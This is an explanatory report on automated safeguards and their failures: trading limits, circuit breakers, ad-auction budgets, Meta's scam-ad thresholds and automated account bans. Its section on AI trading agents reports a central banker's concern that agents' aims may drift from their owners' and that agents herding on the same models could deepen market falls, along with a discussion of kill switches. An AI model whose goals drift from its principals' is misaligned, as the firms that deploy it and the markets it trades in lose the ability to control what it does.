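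Automatic controls stopped most of the basket at several points:

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the order | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system didn't accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $25 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader at 9:10 | the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

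The firm still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage could have been far worse, but the trading program split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had sold by the time the trader cancelled. Orders are split this way to get a better price, but here it also gave the trader time to cancel.

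The staff responsible for watching for such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the order. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the replacement desk's screen, but the staff there didn't escalate them. As the market fell, they phoned other trading desks and checked news services to find out why, without realising that their own firm was selling.

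A separate risk team used software that hid 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the replacement desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, so it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake. At 9:07 they opened a different risk screen, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. They went back to the order, discovered the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it three and a half minutes after opening the risk screen. The trader had approved the order, but was also the person best placed to recognise that something was wrong once they saw a figure that contradicted their expectation.

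This is a good argument for clearer warnings, but a hard block would have been more reliable. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one that cancelled any basket above a set total, $4 billion at the time of the incident. It had been in place since 2013, but the firm hadn't introduced it in London. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident.

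Another control had lost much of its value through neglect. It suspended trading in a stock when the price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised its trigger from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. This was probably reasonable, since normal price movements could otherwise have set it off constantly. But nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and on the day of the incident the control suspended only eight orders. A temporary change needs an expiry date, or at least someone responsible for checking whether it is still necessary.

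The PRA had criticised Citigroup's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. In May 2018 the firm lost $2.7 million on another equity order, partly because its monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by order size. The regulator also found that the firm tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have shown what happened to a very large basket when the price feed was missing.

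### Limits inside the firm

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) made such checks compulsory through Rule 15c3-5. The rule covers every US broker that can trade directly on an exchange, including brokers that let customers trade through their connection.

It requires controls that are reasonably designed to:

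- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others;
- keep trading within the relevant regulations.

The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

The second requirement has brokers check orders individually or over a short period, and the SEC's order against Knight shows why the short period matters. Checking orders one at a time wouldn't necessarily have helped Knight, because its router produced millions of child orders and each could look ordinary. The fault was visible in the total. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have shown a few hundred small orders going in and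 millions coming out.

Citigroup's error shows the same weakness at a larger scale. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket, and 291 of the 349 orders passed the hard blocks. Those orders averaged under $700 million each but totaled $196 billion. A limit on the total is harder to bypass by accident, and it also catches unforeseen faults if they increase the total.

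When Knight failed, the rule had required it to have automatic limits since 2011, and its chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, which he didn't notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Neither the threat of a penalty nor the chief executive's signature had led anyone to discover that the router lacked a working limit. A regulator could learn more by asking a firm to send a deliberately absurd order through a test version of its systems.

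The right pre-trade limit also depends on the orders a firm handles, so the firm has to keep comparing the limit with those orders. After the error, Citigroup cut its limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

Knight had an automatic kill switch for certain strategies, which shut them down when losses passed a preset limit. A manual kill switch still involves some delay because a person has to decide to use it, but the delay can be much shorter if staff don't have to diagnose the fault first. For example, a firm might tell them to disconnect any system whose positions exceed a limit and investigate afterwards.

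Stopping orders doesn't remove the positions a system has already taken. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, it would still have had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold. A stop can even leave a firm worse off for a while if the system has completed only one side of a hedge. These are reasons to plan in advance what to do after a stop, but they rarely justify letting a clearly faulty system keep trading.

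Controls inside a firm can't stop a crash like the one in May 2010. The mutual fund's sale was large but intentional, so a check for mistakes might well have let it through, and a broker can't predict how thousands of other programs will react. Exchanges and regulators have therefore placed further limits on the market as a whole.

### Limits across the market

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks. According to NYSE, they began replacing these in 2013 with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band, often without halting the stock.

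The band is centred on a reference price. The *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, another exchange operator, defines this as the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that price. If the reference price is $100, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105.

Suppose sellers drive the price down until the lowest offer in the market is $95. The stock then enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trading continues if, within that time, somebody buys the shares on offer or the seller cancels the offer. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes. A single mistaken order can therefore be resolved in seconds, while a more persistent problem leads to the pause.

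A band that follows recent prices catches sudden jumps but often misses steady declines. If a stock lost 1% a minute, its price would be only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside the band. After half an hour it would have lost about a quarter of its value without triggering a pause. That may be appropriate if the company has announced terrible news, but the band measures only the speed and size of the price movement, so it would allow the same decline if faulty software were the cause.

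Market-wide circuit breakers cover slower falls that affect many companies by halting all US-listed shares when the S&P 500 drops far enough in a day. Futures have matching limits in the daytime and their own limits overnight, when the stock market is closed. *Limit up/limit down (LULD)*, a broker's guide, gives the stock-band percentages below, and Webull's *Circuit Breaker*, another broker's help page, gives the market-wide figures. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the overnight limits.

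| What moves | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Large company's stock, above $3 | 5% from reference price | 15-second limit state, then a five-minute pause if it persists |
| Most other stocks above $3 | 10% from reference price | Same |
| Stocks from $0.75 to $3 | 20% from reference price | Same |
| S&P 500 index | Down 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| S&P 500 index | Down 13% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
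| S&P 500 index | Down 20% | Halt for the rest of the day |
| US stock-index futures overnight | 3.5% up or down within an hour | Two-minute pause |
| US stock-index futures overnight | 7% up or down | Trading continues, but only within the limit |

A two-minute pause gives programs time to place new orders and may let a trader notice an obvious mistake. A fifteen-minute pause gives people a chance to read the news, call colleagues and switch off a faulty system. Even with the right screen open, Citigroup's trader took three and a half minutes after seeing the first sign of trouble to find and cancel the bad order.

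Pauses can also cause trouble, as they did on 24 August 2015. US share prices fell sharply at the open after heavy losses in China, and the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do that, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them. Many of these traders became cautious or withdrew that morning because some of the underlying stocks had not opened properly or were paused. Some funds then fell far below the value of the shares they held and hit their own price bands, which made it even harder to keep prices in line.

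The bands also apply to rising prices, so a fund that resumed trading at an unrealistically low price could trigger another pause as it rebounded towards a sensible one. Exchanges later changed how they reopen stocks after a halt. The pauses did prevent some trades at absurd prices, so the day's events don't justify removing them. But each pause was based on the price of a single security, while the prices of funds and their holdings depended on each other.

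This is the opposite of the problem in May 2010, when the futures market paused and the stock market kept trading. CME Group had asked regulators for uniform price limits across stocks and the futures and options based on them. The market-wide triggers that these markets now share come close to that for a severe fall. But uniform halts also stop investors who have nothing to do with the problem and may need to trade.

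### AI agents as traders

AI agents could make it harder to predict how programs will interact. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England discussed this in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. She said trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Her main concern was that AI agents might respond in similar ways to the same prompt or event. If many sell after reading the same headline, they could deepen a fall in prices, even if each decision seems sensible alone. The risk is greater if firms build their agents on the same few models, which may share errors. An agent's aims could also drift from those its owner gave it.

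Speaking about both trading and shopping agents, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". The earlier failures support her. Knight's router was executing about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for any approval process, and at Citigroup, a person approved the order that caused the failure. Her argument doesn't rule out having people approve a firm's largest trades, or the limits within which an agent may trade, where there is time to think.

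The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets in which AI agents trade. They want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders do the same thing at once. Breeden suggested that the research could also explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule.

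Circuit breakers already apply to AI agents, because they respond to prices regardless of who is trading. A control specific to AI could act earlier, or stop a faulty model while everyone else kept trading. But an exchange would need to know which orders came from that model, and many orders come from a mixture of human decisions and software.

Switching off many agents at once could also do harm. Some of them would be buying, and the May 2010 crash was most dangerous when almost all the buy orders had disappeared. A simulation could test this by removing the agents halfway through a fall in prices and checking whether prices recover or drop further.

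## Advertising: automated auctions, budgets and ad review

Advertisers also buy ad space through automated auctions, one for each chance to show someone an ad. A single bad bid costs very little, but a fault can repeat it thousands of times overnight before anyone notices.

### One auction

When someone opens a news page with space for an ad, the publisher's software offers that space for auction while the page loads. Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for companies that write bidding software, describes the steps on Google's exchange. Google sends each bidder a request describing the space. The bidder's software decides whether the space suits one of its advertisers and how much to offer, then sends back a price and the ad. The highest bid wins, and its ad appears on the page.

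Bidders typically have 80 to 1,000 milliseconds to reply, including network transit time, according to Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*. Google excludes late bids from the auction and sends fewer requests to bidders that can't consistently meet the deadline in at least 85% of their replies.

Even a full second is too short for a person to read the request and choose a price. A longer deadline wouldn't help, because there are too many requests. Chartboost's *Network Information* gives an average of 150,000 requests a second on that company's exchange. If each one took a person 30 seconds, 4.5 million people would have to be working at any given moment.

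People therefore make their decisions before the auction. An advertiser sets a budget and a maximum bid, and chooses which audience to reach and which kinds of site to avoid. The publisher sets a minimum price and can exclude categories of ad. Google checks each bid against the publisher's rules and rejects ads that it has already disapproved. It also blocks bids above $5 for a single showing, to protect itself and its partners from bugs.

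That ceiling resembles the pre-trade limits that stockbrokers use, and it has the same weakness, which is that it checks each bid separately. A faulty program that bids $4 for a space worth half a cent will pass the check every time, so the advertiser also needs a limit on total spending.

### Budget pacing

A daily budget limits the total, but few advertisers want to spend it all early in the day, so pacing software spreads the spending out. The software works as a control loop, much like a thermostat. Every few moments, it compares what the campaign has spent with the plan, then bids more or less aggressively to close the gap.

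Suppose a campaign has $2,400 for the day and plans to spend $100 an hour. At 9 a.m. a surge of visitors raises its spending to $600 an hour. If the software gets new spending figures every minute, it overspends by about $8 before it lowers its bids. If the figures arrive an hour late, it overspends by $500 before it reacts. It may then cut its bids too far, because the late figures will still show heavy spending for the next hour.

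Some delay is normal, since an exchange may charge for an ad some time after the bidder wins the auction. Exchanges send separate notices for the win and the bill, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

A wrong figure can do more damage than a late one. If the software records only half of what it spends, its count will reach $2,400 when it has spent $4,800. The daily budget won't prevent this if it relies on the same count, so somebody needs to compare the figure with a separate record, such as the exchange's bills.

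Pacing controls how fast an advertiser spends its budget, but not whether the ads are worth buying, so many advertisers also set a cost cap, which limits what they pay for a result such as a sale.

### Meta's overspending fault, 23 April 2023

Early on a Sunday morning in April 2023, Meta's ad system spent many advertisers' money within a few hours on ads that brought in almost no sales. The record consists mainly of short statements from Meta and advertisers' accounts in the trade press, and is much thinner than the regulators' findings on Knight and Citigroup.

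According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, daily budgets gave so little protection because advertisers may set them at 10 or 20 times what they expect to spend, so that ads don't stop during a burst of profitable sales. They rely on a tight cost cap, such as $20.80 per sale, to keep ordinary spending low. That morning the cost caps stopped working, which left the daily budget as the main limit.

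One advertiser with a daily budget of $50,000 normally spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. At 9 a.m. one Sunday, he found frantic messages from his agency saying that the account had already spent $60,000 with almost no sales. His company had an informal threshold of $5,000 a day for investigating spending, but it would not have seen that Sunday's total until Monday's daily report.

Meta's rules allowed its system to exceed a daily budget by 25%, which in his case meant $62,500. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a clothing maker with a $10,000 daily budget who usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. Her account spent $12,500, exactly the maximum. Other advertisers reported spending two to four times their daily budgets, but Meta said in Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers* that it had no evidence of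 exceeding the 25%. If that is right, the budget limit worked as designed and still let the clothing maker spend more than 80 times her usual amount.

Accounts differ on when the overspending occurred. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* puts it between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. on the US East Coast. Meta's notice, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), gives a start time of 1 a.m. Pacific, or 4 a.m. Eastern. Meta temporarily stopped showing ads on its Audience Network, which places ads outside Meta's own platforms. It marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*.

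Meta didn't explain what stopped the overspending. Some advertisers paused their own campaigns, and others had probably reached their budget limits by then. Meta blamed "a problem with an automated system" in a notice to advertisers, quoted in Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that a miscalibration had made some sales campaigns spend faster. Meta didn't say in either statement whether a measurement, the bidding or the cost caps failed first, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this was strictly a pacing failure.

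Refunds were slow and uneven. Meta rejected the clothing maker's claim within days and was still handling others case by case two weeks after the glitch. Six agency executives told AdExchanger that Meta had led them to expect refunds of about half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as ad credit. Some refunds began arriving on 12 May. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* quotes Bloomberg, which found no clear reason why some businesses got more than others. AdExchanger estimated the misspent money at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but Meta gave no total.

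A daily budget of $5,000 would have limited the first advertiser's loss to $6,250, but it might also have stopped his ads on his best sales day of the year. A more selective rule would pause the account when spending passes $5,000 and the shop's own records show no rise in sales. This would sometimes pause a good campaign whose customers buy a day later. But a fault in Meta's system couldn't hide the problem, because the sales figures would come from the shop.

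Meta has since raised the maximum its system can spend in a day from 125% of the budget to 150% and then, by 2024, to 175%, according to an opinion column in AdExchanger. On a $50,000 budget, that increases the possible loss from $62,500 to $87,500.

### How platforms review ads

Ad review is supposed to protect the people who see ads, unlike budgets and cost caps, which protect the advertiser. When an advertiser submits an ad, software checks its content, the page it links to, and signals about the account, such as its age and past behaviour. The software can approve the ad, block it or send it to a person for review. Platforms check some ads again while they are running, because a scammer can change the linked page after approval. Users can also report ads that the software missed.

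Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that the company blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. In 2024 it blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads, according to PPC Land. By the end of 2025, Google's software was reviewing most new ads in its main search format as soon as advertisers submitted them.

Reading only the 8.3 billion bad ads, at 30 seconds per ad, would take about 31,600 people each working six productive hours every day of the year. Google says automation lets its safety experts focus on complex cases, but its announcement doesn't give the number of ads they examine.

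Google also says its systems caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them. Google can count only the ads it eventually identified, so the true miss rate could be above 1%. PPC Land describes the figure as a share of the ads blocked or removed. On that reading, up to 83 million ads may have run before Google caught them. The total of 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed is also a poor measure of success, because it rises both when the software improves and when scammers submit more ads. To estimate the true miss rate, a platform would need people to examine a random sample of the ads it had approved.

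Some of the ads that get through review are flagrantly illegal. OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records over 300 paid ads containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 2026. The ads reached more than 29,000 users. The rule they broke is unambiguous, though a few hundred ads can't establish an overall miss rate.

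### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

Review software can also flag an ad as a probable scam and still let it run, because people set the level of certainty required for it to act. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems rated fraud at least 95% certain. If they rated fraud likely but below that threshold, Meta charged the advertiser more to win auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids".

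Such a threshold can miss most fraudsters even when the software's estimates are perfect. Suppose the software examines 500 suspicious advertisers and correctly gives 100 of them a 97% chance of being fraudulent and the other 400 an 80% chance. With a 95% threshold, the platform bans the first group, which contains 97 fraudsters and three honest businesses. The 320 fraudsters in the second group carry on advertising, so the platform misses 77% of all the fraudsters. An 80% threshold would catch all 417, but the platform would also ban 83 honest businesses.

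A wrongful ban can do serious harm to a business, so a high threshold for a permanent ban is defensible. Short of a ban, a platform can hold the ads until a person has reviewed them, ask the advertiser to prove its identity, or use penalty bids, which make the ads more expensive. Meta told Reuters that scam reports fell in its tests of penalty bids and that revenue fell slightly. But scammers who could afford the higher price could keep advertising, and Meta earned more from each ad it sold them.

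Other documents are stronger evidence that Meta was protecting its revenue than the 95% figure, which doesn't prove it alone. According to one, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit also covered harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake. Meta had estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, so the team could have removed less than 4% of the income from those ads over the six months. Meta also gave bigger customers more chances. It blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising.

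Meta's experience in China suggests that stricter enforcement was technically possible. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had always intended the team to be temporary.

Meta required human review before taking down ads from its large Chinese agency partners, which prolonged the harm from scams. An ad flagged by software stayed up until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. According to one internal document, this gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

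Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried this in November 2025 with ads that offered a 10% weekly return. He placed them through smaller agencies that sold access to the partners' accounts, after telling the agencies he wanted to run banned ads. The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users in a week. Getting them through took little effort, but a single test can't measure how often such ads get through.

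Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also disputed an internal projection that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. He said the projection included many legitimate ads but declined to give a corrected figure.

According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Fewer reports may mean fewer scam ads, but people report only the scams they recognise, and they may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages.

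The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026, relying heavily on the Reuters articles (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Meta has said it will fight the case, and it argued in a court filing that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from seeing misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*). No platform could do that, but the argument is a poor answer to the most serious allegation in the documents, which concerns advertisers that Meta's software had already identified as probable fraudsters.

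## Account enforcement: automated suspensions and appeals

Platforms use software to screen ordinary users' accounts as well as ads. The common complaint about account screening is that it bans people too readily. Suspensions often take effect before anyone at the company has looked at the account, so a human reviewer may see the case only when the user appeals, if at all.

### One account through the process

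A florist who runs her business from an Instagram account might follow 200 local people in one evening and paste the same link under dozens of posts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes the technology that might react. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can repeat an action, which helps stop bots. Matching software compares links, text and pictures with those Meta has already found to break its rules. AI classifiers, which estimate how likely something is to break a rule, can also detect violations that nobody has recorded before.

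Meta can also disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content that other people posted. Schneider (2025) noted this rule change in July 2025 in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*.

Suppose a classifier scores the florist's account between 0 and 1 for spam. A platform might ignore scores below 0.6, send those from 0.6 to 0.95 to a human reviewer, and automatically suspend accounts that score higher. These thresholds are invented, but Meta divides cases between automatic action and human review. Its reviewers first see the violations that are most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely to be real.

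Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation. Lesser violations can lead to strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta removes features from an account with too many strikes and eventually closes it. Meta can also close an account for a single violation it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation content.

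Instagram has few penalties short of a permanent ban. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but stops them from broadcasting live for a set period. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. A florist who never does so would barely notice that penalty, but a permanent ban would take away the account she uses to show her flowers to customers.

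In the EU, the platform must then send her a "statement of reasons". The European Commission says this must explain the restriction clearly and cite the law or rule behind it. She can appeal to Meta, which either restores the account or confirms the ban. If she loses, she can take the case to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but Meta doesn't have to follow its decision.

### Acting before review

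Many fake accounts are created to make money from spam. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes software that finds millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation. A spam account that sends 20 messages a minute would send 1,200 if a reviewer took an hour to reach it. If one of those messages persuades somebody to transfer their savings to a scammer, closing the account later won't recover the money.

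Enforcement actions are too numerous for people to approve each one. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, or about 138 a second.

A platform can lift a suspension, so it has good reason to suspend first when the alternative is an irreversible loss. But the harm to a wrongly suspended user grows until someone corrects the mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists lost friendships, memories and income among the effects of a ban. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Instagram disabled his business account over alleged child sexual exploitation. He appealed right away and was told to expect an answer in one or two days, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing.

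### Base rates and precision

A check can be right about nearly every account and still be wrong about most of the accounts it suspends. This happens when the base rate, the share of accounts that break the rules, is very low. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful:

precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

In an invented example, a platform has one billion accounts, and 0.1% of them, or one million, break its rules. Its software has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it suspends 950,000 of the violators and 4,995,000 of the other 999 million accounts. Its precision, the share of suspended accounts that broke the rules, is 950,000 ÷ 5,945,000, or about 16%. About five of every six suspended accounts therefore broke no rules, even though the software judges 99.5% of all accounts correctly.

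The platform could raise the threshold for suspension. Say this increases the miss rate to 20% but cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05%. Alternatively, it could keep the original threshold and add a second check of every flagged account before suspending it. Say the second check confirms 90% of the violators and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent accounts.

| Invented example | Violators suspended | Violators missed | Innocent accounts suspended | Precision |
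|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 950,000 | 50,000 | 4,995,000 | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 800,000 | 200,000 | 499,500 | 62% |
| Original plus second check | 855,000 | 145,000 | 249,750 | 77% |

Both changes help innocent users a great deal but let more violators through. The second check looks better in the table, but if people do it, spending five minutes on each of the 5.9 million flagged accounts would take about 83,000 working days.

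Reviewers also have to notice the software's mistakes. If they see the same evidence as the software, or defer to its flag, they might uphold the flags on half of the innocent accounts instead of 5%. Precision would then be only about 26%.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users at the end of 2025. At that rate, the original check in the example would have a precision of 91%. If only one account in 10,000 broke the rule, precision would fall below 2%. A false-positive rate that is acceptable for catching fake accounts can therefore be far too high for a rare and serious offence, where a wrongful accusation also does the most damage.

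### What platforms report

Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 92% of them automatically. The table is based on Meta's figures, and its "other" row is the total minus the two categories listed separately.

| Reason for closure | Accounts closed | Closed automatically | Complaints | Accounts restored after complaint | Restored, as share of complaints | Restored, as share of closures |
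|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 37.2 million | 99% | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% | 8% |
| Fraud and deception | 171,000 | 94% | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% | 26% |
| Other | 6.4 million | 51% | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51% | 26% |
| Total | 43.7 million | 92% | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% | 11% |

Some complaints and restorations concern accounts that Meta closed earlier, so the percentages are approximate. They still differ greatly between "account integrity" and other closures, which the total doesn't show. "Account integrity" probably consists mostly of fake and spam accounts, although Meta also uses that policy against people who break other rules. Outside that category, Meta restored roughly one account for every four it closed. Only about half of the closures in the "other" row were automatic, so people may have made some of the mistakes.

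In early September 2026, the EU's transparency database held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, and the European Commission classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is weak evidence about account bans because, as Maynard points out, most of the entries come from Google Shopping, which removes product listings in huge numbers. On TikTok, software made 94.1% of about 104 million removals without human review in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today.

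Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate across all moderation decisions may be different, because people who appeal aren't a random sample.

Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly suspended users appeal, along with 40 who did break the rules. The platform restores the accounts of 50 wrongly suspended users and two rule-breakers, so it reverses 52% of the appealed suspensions, although only 10% of all its suspensions were wrong. If it rejected every appeal, the reversal rate would be zero, but the same 100 suspensions would still be wrong.

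Reversals are an unreliable measure of errors, even as a share of all decisions. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that it later reverses, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. Meta notes that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For ordinary posts on Instagram, the rate ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. The software may be worse at Danish, or Danish speakers may be more likely to appeal.

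Appeals Centre Europe's reversal rate depends heavily on whether default decisions are counted. When the centre could examine the disputed material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In most other cases the platform didn't supply the material, so the centre found for the user by default. Including those decisions would raise the reversal rate to 88%, although they don't show whether the platforms were right.

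Account suspensions are the worst affected. By March 2026 users had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It had been able to decide fewer than 150 of these on the evidence, and overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. The other eligible users could at best get a default ruling, which does little to help them recover their accounts.

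A better way to measure mistakes is to have people check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a method for posts and other content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% and 92%, respectively, for the first half of 2026.

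Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This is consistent with about one removal in ten being wrong, because platforms remove only a small share of posts. The mistakes numbered more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Averages can also hide short increases in errors. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

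These numbers are useful, but Meta's own reviewers check the samples, and the measure covers content rather than accounts. Removing a post that breaks the rules can count as correct even if banning its author was an overreaction.

### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

In 2025 many people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their accounts, often after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Instagram suspended one of them, a man from Aberdeen whom the BBC called David, on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram account and his linked Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to the BBC report reproduced by Muffett (2025) in *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*.

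Meta restored the accounts of three people who were in touch with the BBC shortly after journalists raised their cases, according to a copy of the BBC's report posted on The Announcer. Meta declined to comment. By the time the BBC published *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people had contacted it about bans, and some feared the police would get involved.

Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider one, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. Meta said that both people and AI enforced its rules. More than 36,000 people signed a petition about the bans, but that doesn't show how many bans were wrongful, and some of those complaining may have broken the rules. The restored accounts are better evidence, because they show that Meta could recognise at least some of its mistakes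 once it had a reason to look again, which an appeal is supposed to provide.

The Oversight Board heard similar complaints when it took its first case about an account ban, which it decided in June 2026. It received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been accused of child exploitation, and some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but still couldn't get useful help.

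The Board called these reports anecdotal, but it said an appeal isn't effective if it runs the decision through the same automated process again. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, platforms to disclose the role of automation, and people to review borderline cases first. It considers this especially important where a single violation can close an account.

Meta's figures don't show how often a person reviews an appeal. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from Facebook and Instagram users about their own content or accounts. That is good service if someone considered the user's explanation, but the appeal offered little if software just repeated its original decision. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions breaches EU law.

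The case before the Board concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts only after she complained to employees she knew, and it found the threats and banned the account only after a second complaint through them. The Board upheld the ban. Meta's systems were apparently missing credible threats in the same year that users were complaining of baseless bans, so raising or lowering one threshold would have made one of the two problems worse.

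### The father and the medical photographs

In February 2021, a toddler in San Francisco needed a doctor, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The boy's father, whom the *New York Times* later identified only as Mark, took pictures of his son's genitals on his phone, and Mark's wife sent them. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the child recovered. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", according to Gizmodo. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that he lost his emails, contacts, photos and phone plan.

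Google uses hash matching to find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, and AI to look for new ones. A photograph a parent has just taken won't match a known image, so the AI had to make the first judgment in this case.

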